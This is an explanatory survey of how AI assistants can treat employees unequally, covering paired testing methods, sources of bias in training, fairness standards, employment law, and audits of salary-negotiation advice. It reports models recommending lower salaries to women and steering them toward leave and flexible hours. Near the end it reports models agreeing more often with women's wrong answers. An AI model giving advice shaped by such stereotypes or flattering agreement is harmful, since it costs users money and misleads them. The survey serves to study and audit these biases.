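# Unequal Treatment of Employees by AI Assistants: Finding It, Correcting It and Avoiding Overcorrection

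## How an assistant can come to treat employees differently

AI assistants are chatbots and agents built on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Employees ask them what salary to request and how to word an email, and managers use them to compare applicants or draft performance reviews. An assistant treats employees differently when its help or assessment changes with who the person is, even though everything relevant to the job is the same.

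Two marketing managers, both 35 and with the same record, may ask an assistant what salary to negotiate for and receive different figures because one mentions being a woman and the other a man. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 6,000 questions of this kind, covering three occupations and two ages. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men.

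### The employee as user and the employee as the person judged

In that example, the employee is the user. But when a manager pastes two employees' records into an assistant and asks which of them deserves the promotion, the employees are being judged and take no part in the conversation. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to the person judged "third-person". Most earlier research dealt with third-person fairness, in tasks such as résumé screening and loan approval, although individuals may well use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

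An assistant may judge employees or help them, and equal treatment in one situation is only weak evidence of equal treatment in the other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that never recommends against a Black applicant but still gives more hedged career guidance to users whose messages suggest that they are women or of lower status. A judgement usually ends in a choice or a score, which testers can count, whereas help varies by degree. For example, a negotiating plan can be bolder or more cautious, a draft richer or plainer, and a list of options longer or shorter. Some requests involve both situations. When a manager asks for help with a performance review, the manager is the user and the employee is the person judged, so the answer could depend on cues about either.

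### What a model can pick up

A cue is anything in the input from which a model could infer who a person is. These are the main ones at work:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated gender | "As a woman in sales, what should I ask for?" |
| Name | A signature, or the heading of a pasted résumé |
| Register, the manner of writing | "Perhaps we might soften this a little?" rather than "Soften this." |
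| Fluency | The grammatical slips of someone writing in a second language |
| Dialect | Features of African American English or of a regional Spanish |
| Language | The same question in Spanish rather than English |
| Stored history | A saved note that the user has two small children |

Few of these cues point to only one trait. In an example from Abeliuk and colleagues, the name María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and social class to a Chilean reader. The model also receives names only some of the time. According to Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of that user's chats in 2024. Register, however, is present in every message. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) took from sociolinguistics four habits more common among women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and expressive adjectives such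 as "lovely". Many men write this way too, but few people choose these habits deliberately, so few could drop them at will.

A model can also infer a trait that nobody stated. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to detect which group it pointed to. In three small open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2), stereotyped topics alone moved the internal state towards a particular group, especially for gender and race. In one example, Gemma took a user for a woman after a conversation about clothing design, although he had introduced himself as a man.

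A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the answer. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether it does in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topic, one with cultural or age-related hints and one without, and ended each with a request for five films. The further the hints moved the model's internal state, the more the film lists tended to differ, with correlations as high as 0.87. Removing the internal signal weakened the effect in some models. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was White changed none.

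Film recommendations differ from career advice, and invented conversations contain more hints about the user than real ones do. Abeliuk and colleagues cite later work by Neplenbroek and others in which models struggled to infer users' backgrounds from realistic conversation histories. Unstated traits can affect an answer, but the artificial tests probably exaggerate how often they do.

### Where a difference can come from

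Researchers cannot tell from an assistant's answers alone where a difference in treatment comes from. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot separate the effects of the original training text, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the random choice of words. Researchers who want to separate these effects mostly use open models, whose developers publish intermediate versions.

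Some differences begin with associations in raw text. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. If "nurse" often appears near "she", the model predicts better by linking the two, and either word in a prompt then makes the other more likely. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked this process across more than 780 saved versions of open models. They measured how often each version gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite, for instance a sentence calling Italians lazy rather than diligent. In a small version of OLMo 2, this preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of initial training. It was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together in the training text more often than chance would predict. That correlation was absent at the start, appeared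 by the 2,000th training step and largely persisted through later training.

No single part of the training text seems to be responsible for the stereotypes. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit, the models trained without it had gender scores closer to even, but their race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. These were small models choosing between sentences, so the results explain how a model picks up a stereotype but don't show how much it would affect pay advice.

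Post-training can also add habits. A base model, trained only on raw text, continues whatever text it is given, and post-training turns it into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers, one marked as better, and make answers like the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rating model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

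In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested one model, OLMo 3 7B, after each of these stages. They asked for stories about workers, giving an occupation and an education but no gender, and recorded the worker's gender in each story. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about men and women equally often, the last figure would mean that about 76% of the stories were about women. Stereotypes remained, with carpenters still nearly always men and secretaries nearly always women.

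The fine-tuning examples do not obviously explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and they mostly associated the tested occupations with men. Some of the first increase may come from the test itself, because the base model needed a differently worded prompt. The later increases are not affected by this difference in wording, but their margins of error overlap.

Other studies found that post-training can shift bias in different directions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training and found the later versions 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants for interview. In the OLMo models, they traced this change to supervised fine-tuning, which was also the stage that most improved the models' ability to choose by qualifications. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender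 stereotypes were about 3 to 12 times rarer in four OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations than in the same models before reinforcement learning. This need not contradict the persistent bias that Yahia and colleagues observed, because they measured preferences between sentences, while Eloundou and colleagues compared finished answers, and a model can keep an association that rarely appears in its answers.

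A model may also treat employees differently because it imitates how they write. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (*Do language models accommodate their users?*, 2025) had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one side of existing dialogues, then compared the results with what the original speaker had written. The models matched the length of the previous message more closely than the human had in 62.5% of the comparisons, and reused more of its words in 79.2%. Versions with post-training generally imitated less than base models. An employee who writes briefly and tentatively may therefore get a brief, tentative draft even if the model has inferred nothing about gender.

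Imitation does not seem to fully explain the difference, though. Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two versions, one with language habits more common among women and one without. GPT-4 gave plainer and less formal answers to the first version. If it had simply been copying, the complexity of a request should have predicted the complexity of the answer, but it accounted for at most 34% of the variation, and usually far less. They measured only particular features, so they could have missed a subtler imitation of tone.

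Deliberate personalisation is the only source of different treatment that developers advertise. ChatGPT has custom instructions, which users write about themselves, and a memory that saves facts and draws on past chats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used both features to give ChatGPT-4o a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked about other subjects in new chats. The answers followed the implied politics, with more about "economy" for the Republican-leaning user and more about "democracy" for the Democratic-leaning one. The experiment used only three accounts and eight questions, but a remark about childcare could affect a later answer about promotion in the same way.

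Developers can also personalise models in other ways. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, used conversation summaries and questionnaires, and mentions training on a user's own data as an alternative. Its instructions told the model to use the information supplied but not to speculate further about the user. In practice, it is hard to separate using information from speculating. A memory feature may store only a name, but an association learned from raw text years earlier can still lead the model to make assumptions about the user.

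### How a paired test works

Testers can check whether a cue changes a model's answer by sending two inputs that differ only in that cue and comparing the answers. The method is older than chatbots. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent thousands of fictitious job applications and received 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. For pay advice, the equivalent measure is the advice gap, which is the average figure recommended to men minus the average recommended to otherwise identical women.

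When the cue is a name, the rest of the request can stay the same word for word. Register is harder to isolate because the wording is itself the cue, so the two versions have to ask for the same thing in different words. Van Koevering and Field had people check a sample of their rewritten requests, and a majority judged that 57 of 60 had kept the original task.

A single pair of answers can't show that an assistant treats two employees differently, because assistants choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Eloundou and colleagues describe a chatbot that suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of comparisons between a woman and a man, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the reverse will happen. Subtracting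 one rate from the other correctly gives zero, but a measured result will only be reliably close to zero after many comparisons.

Detecting a smaller difference takes more answers. If a model picks a candidate half the time, the share in 20 answers will typically stray from 50% by about 11 percentage points through chance alone (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20). Halving that error takes four times as many answers. Bone and colleagues ran 760 hiring comparisons in eight demographic versions, 20 times each, for a total of 121,600 answers per model. They listed each candidate first in half the runs because order can sway a model.

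A sound test varies the wording, the occupation and the names as well as repeating each question, because the result for a single question can depend on its exact wording. In one real request that Eloundou and colleagues examined, ChatGPT's project suggestions varied with the user's name when the request was for "5" projects, but not when "5" was changed to "some".

In published tests, pay advice tends to favour men, while hiring decisions often favour women. Bone and colleagues note that the direction of bias varied across earlier hiring studies.

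## Deciding which differences count as unfair

A paired test can show that a cue changed an assistant's answer, but not that the change was unfair. An assistant that answers a Spanish question in Spanish has responded to a cue, but not unfairly. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a study of hidden influences on model decisions, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" for any systematic shift that an attribute causes. They leave open whether the shift is inappropriate, since that depends on the task. Testers therefore have to choose a standard of fairness before they can say that an assistant has failed.

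### Four standards

The simplest standard is identical treatment, which requires the answer to stay the same whatever the cue, apart from chance variation. It is most convincing when the cue is irrelevant to the request. If two people with the same record ask what salary to request, and one signs as Anna and the other as Tom, they should get the same figure. A tester can check this without deciding what men and women need. But identical treatment works badly when the cue is relevant. For example, an employee who is about to give birth and one whose partner is about to give birth might both ask how much leave they can take. Many countries give them different entitlements, so the same answer could be wrong for one of them.

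Equal quality allows answers to differ as long as they are equally good. This suits open-ended help such as writing cover letters, where two good answers rarely match word for word. A tester who insisted on identical text would report many harmless differences. But someone has to rate the answers, and if an assistant advises men to pursue promotion and women to pursue flexible hours, a rater who sees one answer at a time could give both full marks.

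Under equal results, we compare outcomes between groups, such as how many men and women an assistant recommends for interview. The great advantage of this standard is that it can expose harm from a rule that looks neutral. Suppose an assistant writes weaker application letters whenever the request is full of hedges. A test that changes only the name from a man's to a woman's would find no difference, but if more women hedge, more women will send weak letters.

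US regulators have long used a rough version of this standard, the four-fifths rule, which treats a gap as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) includes the rule in a proposed hiring audit. An assistant that recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women has a ratio of 70%, so it would fall short of the threshold. The ratio doesn't explain the gap, though. The men may have had more relevant experience. Requiring equal results also makes little sense when people want different things. If more women than men ask how to move to part-time work, an assistant that answers them all well will produce unequal hours.

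The remaining standard, justified difference, permits different answers only when a need the user has stated, or a fact relevant to the request, justifies them. It allows useful personalisation, so an employee who mentions a hearing impairment should get different advice about a noisy office. However, people disagree about what is relevant, and it is easy to find a plausible reason for a difference afterwards. "As a woman in sales, what should I ask for?" is a hard case because the user may want advice about discrimination or may only be describing herself.

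### A woman who has not mentioned family

Suppose a woman has an offer for a marketing job and asks an assistant what to negotiate. She says nothing about family. The assistant ranks parental leave third on its list, but tenth for a man who sends the same message. These positions are invented, though Born and colleagues did find that models tended to rank parental leave higher for women. The four standards give different verdicts:

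| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment | Fails | Only the gender changed, and the ranking moved |
| Equal quality | Probably passes | Both lists are sensible and contain the same items |
| Equal results | Unknown | It depends on what each person goes on to negotiate |
| Justified difference | Fails | She stated no need for leave, and her gender does not reveal one |

Whether raters judge the lists equal in quality depends on how they define quality. Born and colleagues stress that the models in their audit emphasized different goals for women, rather than simply giving them less information or worse advice. Each suggestion could be reasonable on its own, but raters who scored the lists by their likely effect on pay might still judge them unequal.

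Testers cannot tell from the answers alone whether men and women get equal results. Born and colleagues measured the advice but not what users did with it. Even with the final contracts, testers would have to decide whether more leave and fewer shares is as good as the reverse. They can tell clearly whether treatment is identical, but that standard doesn't determine how to correct a difference, because the assistant would pass whether it moved leave up to third for men or down to tenth for women.

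One argument for the ranking is that women may, on average, care more about flexible terms and less about pay than men do, so an assistant that knows nothing else about the user could reasonably start from that average. A woman might also hesitate to raise leave herself, for fear of seeming uncommitted, and be glad that the assistant mentioned it.

Another argument for advising women differently is that employers may penalise them for negotiating. In experiments published in 2007, Hannah Riley Bowles (who also worked on the audit of AI advice), Linda Babcock and Lei Lai found that evaluators generally penalised women more than men for asking for higher pay. A good adviser might therefore suggest that a woman word her request differently. But this is a reason to change her tactics, not her goals, so it doesn't justify ranking leave above shares. If the assistant responds to the risk by suggesting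 a lower salary, the woman loses money because of prejudice the employer has not yet shown.

Born and colleagues consider the ranking a form of steering. They object to judging an individual by the average of a group, which economists call statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. They also doubt that the averages reflect fixed preferences, because workplace norms and expected childcare shape what people say they want. They cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw how much pay they would lose in the long term. A list that puts leave near the top could therefore help create the preference it is based on. The user is unlikely to notice, because she never sees the list a man would have received.

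Unlike a printed guide, an assistant can ask a woman whether leave or flexible hours matter to her, and ask a man the same question. When one short question would show what she wants, the group average adds little and a wrong guess may cost her money. The case for relying on averages is stronger when the assistant has only one chance to answer, although even then it could mention leave to everyone.

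### When a model should recognise group differences

Guessing an individual's wishes from her gender is different from knowing facts about groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has too often treated any distinction between groups as prejudice. They examined 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for making no distinction. They suggest such tests are common partly because testers can easily swap one group for another and check whether the answer changes, without considering history or context, and partly because recent US law has moved in the same direction.

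They think tests of this kind are too strict in some respects and too lenient in others. One test they criticise as too strict expects a model to be equally willing to recommend going on a date with a person of any age or gender. Most such tests are also too lenient because they overlook that the same false statement can harm one group more than another. For example, falsely calling someone a terrorist can do more harm if that person is Muslim than if they are an atheist.

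Wang and colleagues measure difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups where a distinction is called for. One of their questions describes a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model must choose which item the shop might refuse to allow at an interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that treated the two alike would give an applicant bad advice.

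Their eight sets of questions each contain 1,000 that call for a distinction and 1,000 that call for equal treatment, and each set yields two scores:

- Difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction
- Contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes between them in 200 of the others. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A model that never distinguished between groups would score zero for difference awareness, while one that always did would score lower for contextual awareness.

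The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then deny it. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make them even where they shouldn't.

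The strength of this evidence depends on the type of question. Four of the eight sets have factual answers, such as which employees the law protects or which groups are overrepresented in a job. The other four depend on values. In an example from one of these, the question is which group should be the focus of a greater effort to increase its number of management analysts, and the answer counted as right is "Black Americans". Many people would dispute that. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets whose values they share. All the questions are multiple-choice and many assume a US setting, so the scores give only a rough idea of how a model would write career advice.

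Difference awareness does not justify the parental-leave ranking. An assistant should know that employers may penalise women for negotiating, and say so when a user asks about it, but it should not assume that a particular woman wants leave more than money. A model's contextual awareness score falls when it draws unwarranted distinctions like this one, so the two scores together measure whether it differentiates between people when, and only when, that is justified.

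### What employment law forbids

US employment law contains a version of identical treatment and a weaker version of equal results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Employers cannot justify it with a group average, even an accurate one. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average.

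Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that harm one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black workers and were not significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

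1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The law therefore does not require equal results. Using an assistant that selects fewer women may be lawful if it selects for something the job requires and no equally good method would select more women.

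Title VII protects majority groups too. Marlean Ames, a straight woman working for the state of Ohio, said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lower court had required people from majority groups to meet a higher standard of evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule on 5 June 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* records. The justices reasoned that the law protects "any individual", whether from a majority or a minority group, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. They did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, and returned the case to the lower courts.

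An employer that finds its hiring tool biased against women cannot simply add points to every woman's score, because men could then claim disparate treatment. The city of New Haven faced a similar problem when white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. It discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. Removing an irrelevant cue from the tool is safer than adjusting scores by group, because every applicant then faces the same rule.

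Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, although the statute has not changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, gave its offices about two weeks to close every investigation based on disparate impact, as the law firm Seyfarth reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

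On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. It said that disparate impact should count only where it indicates a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that its lenient test for employers contradicts Title VII.

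The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on selecting employees, which contain the four-fifths rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Final action is planned for November 2026 and would take effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Employers still have reason to check for unequal results. *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and that employees can still bring their own claims in federal court. Many states, including California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York, also allow such claims. Statistics can also matter in cases of deliberate discrimination. According to another article in the National Law Review, federal agencies that dropped their own disparate-impact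 rules said that unequal outcomes could still help prove intent.

The European Union (EU) makes a similar distinction. Its 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work forbids direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of sex. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Separate directives cover race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. EU law allows somewhat more than this when a measure helps an underrepresented sex, but within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women in fields where women were underrepresented. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment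 tools.

### Which of an assistant's answers the law reaches

Employment law applies much more readily to decisions about employees than to advice given to them. Title VII binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. If a manager asks an assistant to rank two candidates and rejects one because the assistant marked her down for being a woman, the employer is responsible for the decision, no matter who built the assistant.

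If an employee asks a chatbot on her own account how much pay to request, and it suggests a lower figure because she is a woman, the advice may cost her as much as a biased offer would. But Title VII will usually not apply, because the developer is not her employer and the chatbot has neither hired her nor set her pay. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that the recent US legal shift against recognising group differences does not generally extend to generative models. Other laws, such as those on consumer services, may apply to the developer, but they vary by place.

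Some uses may or may not fall under employment discrimination law. If an employer provides an AI career coach that steers women towards flexible hours and men towards promotion, employees could argue that Title VII covers the coach as part of their training or a benefit of the job. A recruitment platform whose assistant shows women fewer senior posts might count as an employment agency. In the EU, the 2006 directive explicitly covers access to vocational guidance, which could include some career-advice tools, although the directive long predates them.

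The type of cue also matters. Sex and race are protected traits, but a tentative writing style is not. If an employer's assistant rates tentative writers lower, a woman could bring a disparate-impact claim on the grounds that the practice harms more women than men. A disparate-treatment claim would require her to show that the employer used writing style as a stand-in for sex.

When an assistant judges employees, the law makes identical treatment the natural starting point, with a check for unequal results. When it advises them, testers have more freedom to choose a standard, and justified difference fits better because it allows the assistant to respond to needs that users state. In a simple paired test, the two standards usually lead to the same verdict. If neither user has stated a need and the request does not depend on any fact about a group, nothing can justify a different answer.

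## Testing whether names and stated gender change career advice

Negotiating a job offer suits a paired test well. The question has no single right answer, so a cue can influence the model's response, and the response includes a salary figure that testers can average. Born and colleagues based their audit on this situation, and testers could reuse most of their procedure for other kinds of advice.

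### From open questions to a fixed list

Born and colleagues first tested what models recommend when their answers are unrestricted. They modelled their questions on those of mid-level and senior professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. The questions gave little information about the candidate, so the model had a lot to fill in. Users stated outright that they were a woman or a man. They were 35 or 45 years old and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The 6,000 queries produced about 500 answers for each of the 12 combinations.

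Written advice is harder to compare than salaries, so the researchers extracted the negotiable items from every answer, 139,151 items in all. They then used software and manual checks to group different wordings of the same item, which gave them a list of employment terms they could count.

In the second study, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. This makes it harder to search through many comparisons and present the most striking one as the one they had planned. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). This time, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. They used several names for each gender so that one unusual name could not produce the result. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 terms from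 the first study's list by priority.

Open questions resemble real use, but the answers vary so much in form that comparing them takes a lot of interpretation. Answers are easy to compare when the model ranks a fixed list, though it might never have raised some of those items itself. A user who states their gender outright, by writing "I am a woman", may also seem to be asking for advice specific to women. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, raises a similar concern about asking a model for a salary "based on the name only", because that wording may encourage the model to use the name more than simply including the name in the question would.

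### How large the pay gaps were

In the first study, men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of occupation and age, with an average gap of $2,408 (95% confidence interval: $2,097 to $2,720). In the second study, all four models recommended more for men. The gap averaged $5,820. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.

That average describes none of the models well. Each model answered the same number of questions, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for more than two-thirds of the pooled gap. The average for the other three is about $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gap's consistent direction and the results for each model than on the average. An employer choosing an assistant needs the figure for that model, preferably for the version it will use. The study tested none of the strongest models available when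 it appeared in October 2026, and its results may not hold for them.

Even a large average gap can be hard to see in individual answers. The gaps in the second study were between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the recommendations follow a bell curve and we pick one man's answer and one woman's at random, the man's figure would be higher about 54% of the time with the smallest gap and about 65% with the largest. A woman who compared her answer with one male colleague's would often find hers was higher.

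The models also gave men wider salary ranges, by $2,961 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues take this to mean the models encouraged men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Men's higher target salaries could explain part of the difference if a model sets its range as a percentage of the salary.

### What a gap could cost over ten years

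Raises are usually percentages, so a difference in starting pay grows. Suppose a man and a woman start a year's work with salaries that differ by *g* dollars, and both receive raises of 3% a year. Over ten years, the difference in their total pay is:

*g* × (1 + 1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03⁹) = *g* × (1.03¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 11.46 × *g*

| Gap in starting pay | Source of the figure | Total over ten years |
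|---|---|---|
| $1,594 | Llama 3.3 70B | about $18,300 |
| $2,408 | First study | about $27,600 |
| $5,820 | Average of the four models | about $66,700 |
| $15,915 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about $182,400 |

These totals assume that a woman whose assistant suggests $15,915 less ends up earning $15,915 less. Born and colleagues did not test this. Many employers have fixed pay bands, and a sensible candidate will also look at job advertisements or ask colleagues. The calculation also ignores tax, inflation and changes of job.

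The true loss is therefore probably smaller. The total is proportional to the starting gap, so if a quarter of the largest gap remained after negotiation, the loss over ten years would be about $45,600. There is some reason to expect at least some loss, since Born and colleagues cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation influenced the result.

### What the models advised women and men to ask for

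In the first study, the advice also differed on terms other than pay. Standard terms such as health insurance and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both genders, but less standard ones did not. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support, 69% for parental leave and 68% for mental health support and wellness programmes. Men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement, 64% for severance packages and 61% for stock options or other equity.

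These are shares of mentions, so they do not tell us how often a term came up. A term could appear in only a few answers and still go mostly to one gender. The ranking task avoids this problem because every model had to place all 25 terms every time. These were the largest differences:

| Employment term | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Women |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Women |
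| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Women |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Women |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | Men |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 | Men |
| Severance package | 0.73 | Men |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | Men |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | Men |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that gender made no difference. Suppose a term is in the top five on half of the men's lists. On the usual interpretation of odds ratios for rankings, a ratio of 2.26 would put it in the top five on about 69% of the women's lists, and a ratio of 0.61 on about 38%. These are tendencies, and many women would still get a list with equity near the top.

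The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. With 80,000 answers, even very small differences can be statistically significant, so the pattern of differences is more informative than their number.

To check whether the gender difference followed traditional roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner, who earns the household's money, or with a caregiver. They then compared these ratings with the difference between the term's importance for men and for women. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less importance the models tended to give it for men relative to women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where −1 means the two orderings are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated. The estimate is imprecise because there were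 only 25 terms (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but even −0.45 would still be a clear relationship. The relationship also appeared in each of the four models separately.

The differences are therefore unlikely to be random, since random differences probably wouldn't correlate with what people think of mothers and fathers. But the correlation doesn't explain how the models came to give this advice. They could have absorbed a stereotype or learned what men and women have tended to ask for, and either could produce the same ranking.

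The audit covered US jobs, in English, and the second study used only names typical of white Americans. In a country where the law guarantees long parental leave, there may be little to negotiate about. The gaps that Born and colleagues measured may also differ for women who are not white. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a 2024 audit by Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko, which used 42 question templates, found that models gave the least advantageous advice about people with names common among Black women.

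### Earlier tests of pay advice

Researchers had found similar but smaller gaps in older models. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, tested four versions of ChatGPT, from a June 2023 GPT-3.5 model to GPT-4o. They described a recent graduate about to join Google as a programme manager and asked what the opening salary offer should be. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and wrote each question once as the employee and once as the hiring manager. They sent each of the resulting 7,600 prompts to each model 13 times, for a total of 98,800 queries per model.

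When the employee asked, all four versions suggested a higher salary for "he/him" than for "she/her", by an average of about $1,000, or roughly 1%. When the manager asked, the salaries GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o suggested for "he" and "she" did not differ by a statistically significant amount. An assistant can therefore treat a woman unequally when advising her even if it doesn't when advising someone else about her.

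Other factors affected the advice much more than gender. GPT-4o suggested on average $22,357 more to an employee than to a manager asking about the same person. The oldest and newest versions differed by more than $20,000 in their advice to employees. For an individual graduate in 2024, the choice of model could therefore matter far more than the model's gender bias. The bias is still harmful because every version disadvantaged women when they asked for themselves, whereas anyone could have ended up with the less generous model.

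The experiment also shows why testers should compare women with men rather than with users of unstated gender. Eight of the ten largest pronoun gaps were between prompts that mentioned pronouns and prompts that didn't. For example, the later GPT-3.5 model suggested $3,936 more to an employee who gave "they/them" pronouns than to one who gave none. Any sentence about pronouns could change the answer, so a test that compared "My pronouns are she/her" with a prompt that didn't mention pronouns couldn't separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of mentioning pronouns.

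Averages are also safer than medians here. GPT-4o's median suggestion to employees was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", although the averages were only $809 apart. The models tended to answer in multiples of $5,000, so a small shift in their answers could move the median by $5,000 or not at all.

A year later, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, compared pay advice with more conventional tests of bias. They used four main models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. In a knowledge test, they told each model that it was a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee, and gave it 1,800 multiple-choice questions. Only two of 720 comparisons between identities showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

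Next, the user gave an answer to a question and asked whether it was correct. In every case with a significant gender difference, the models agreed more often with women, even when the answer was wrong. It is doubtful whether this counts as favouring women, because someone who is wrong is usually better off being told.

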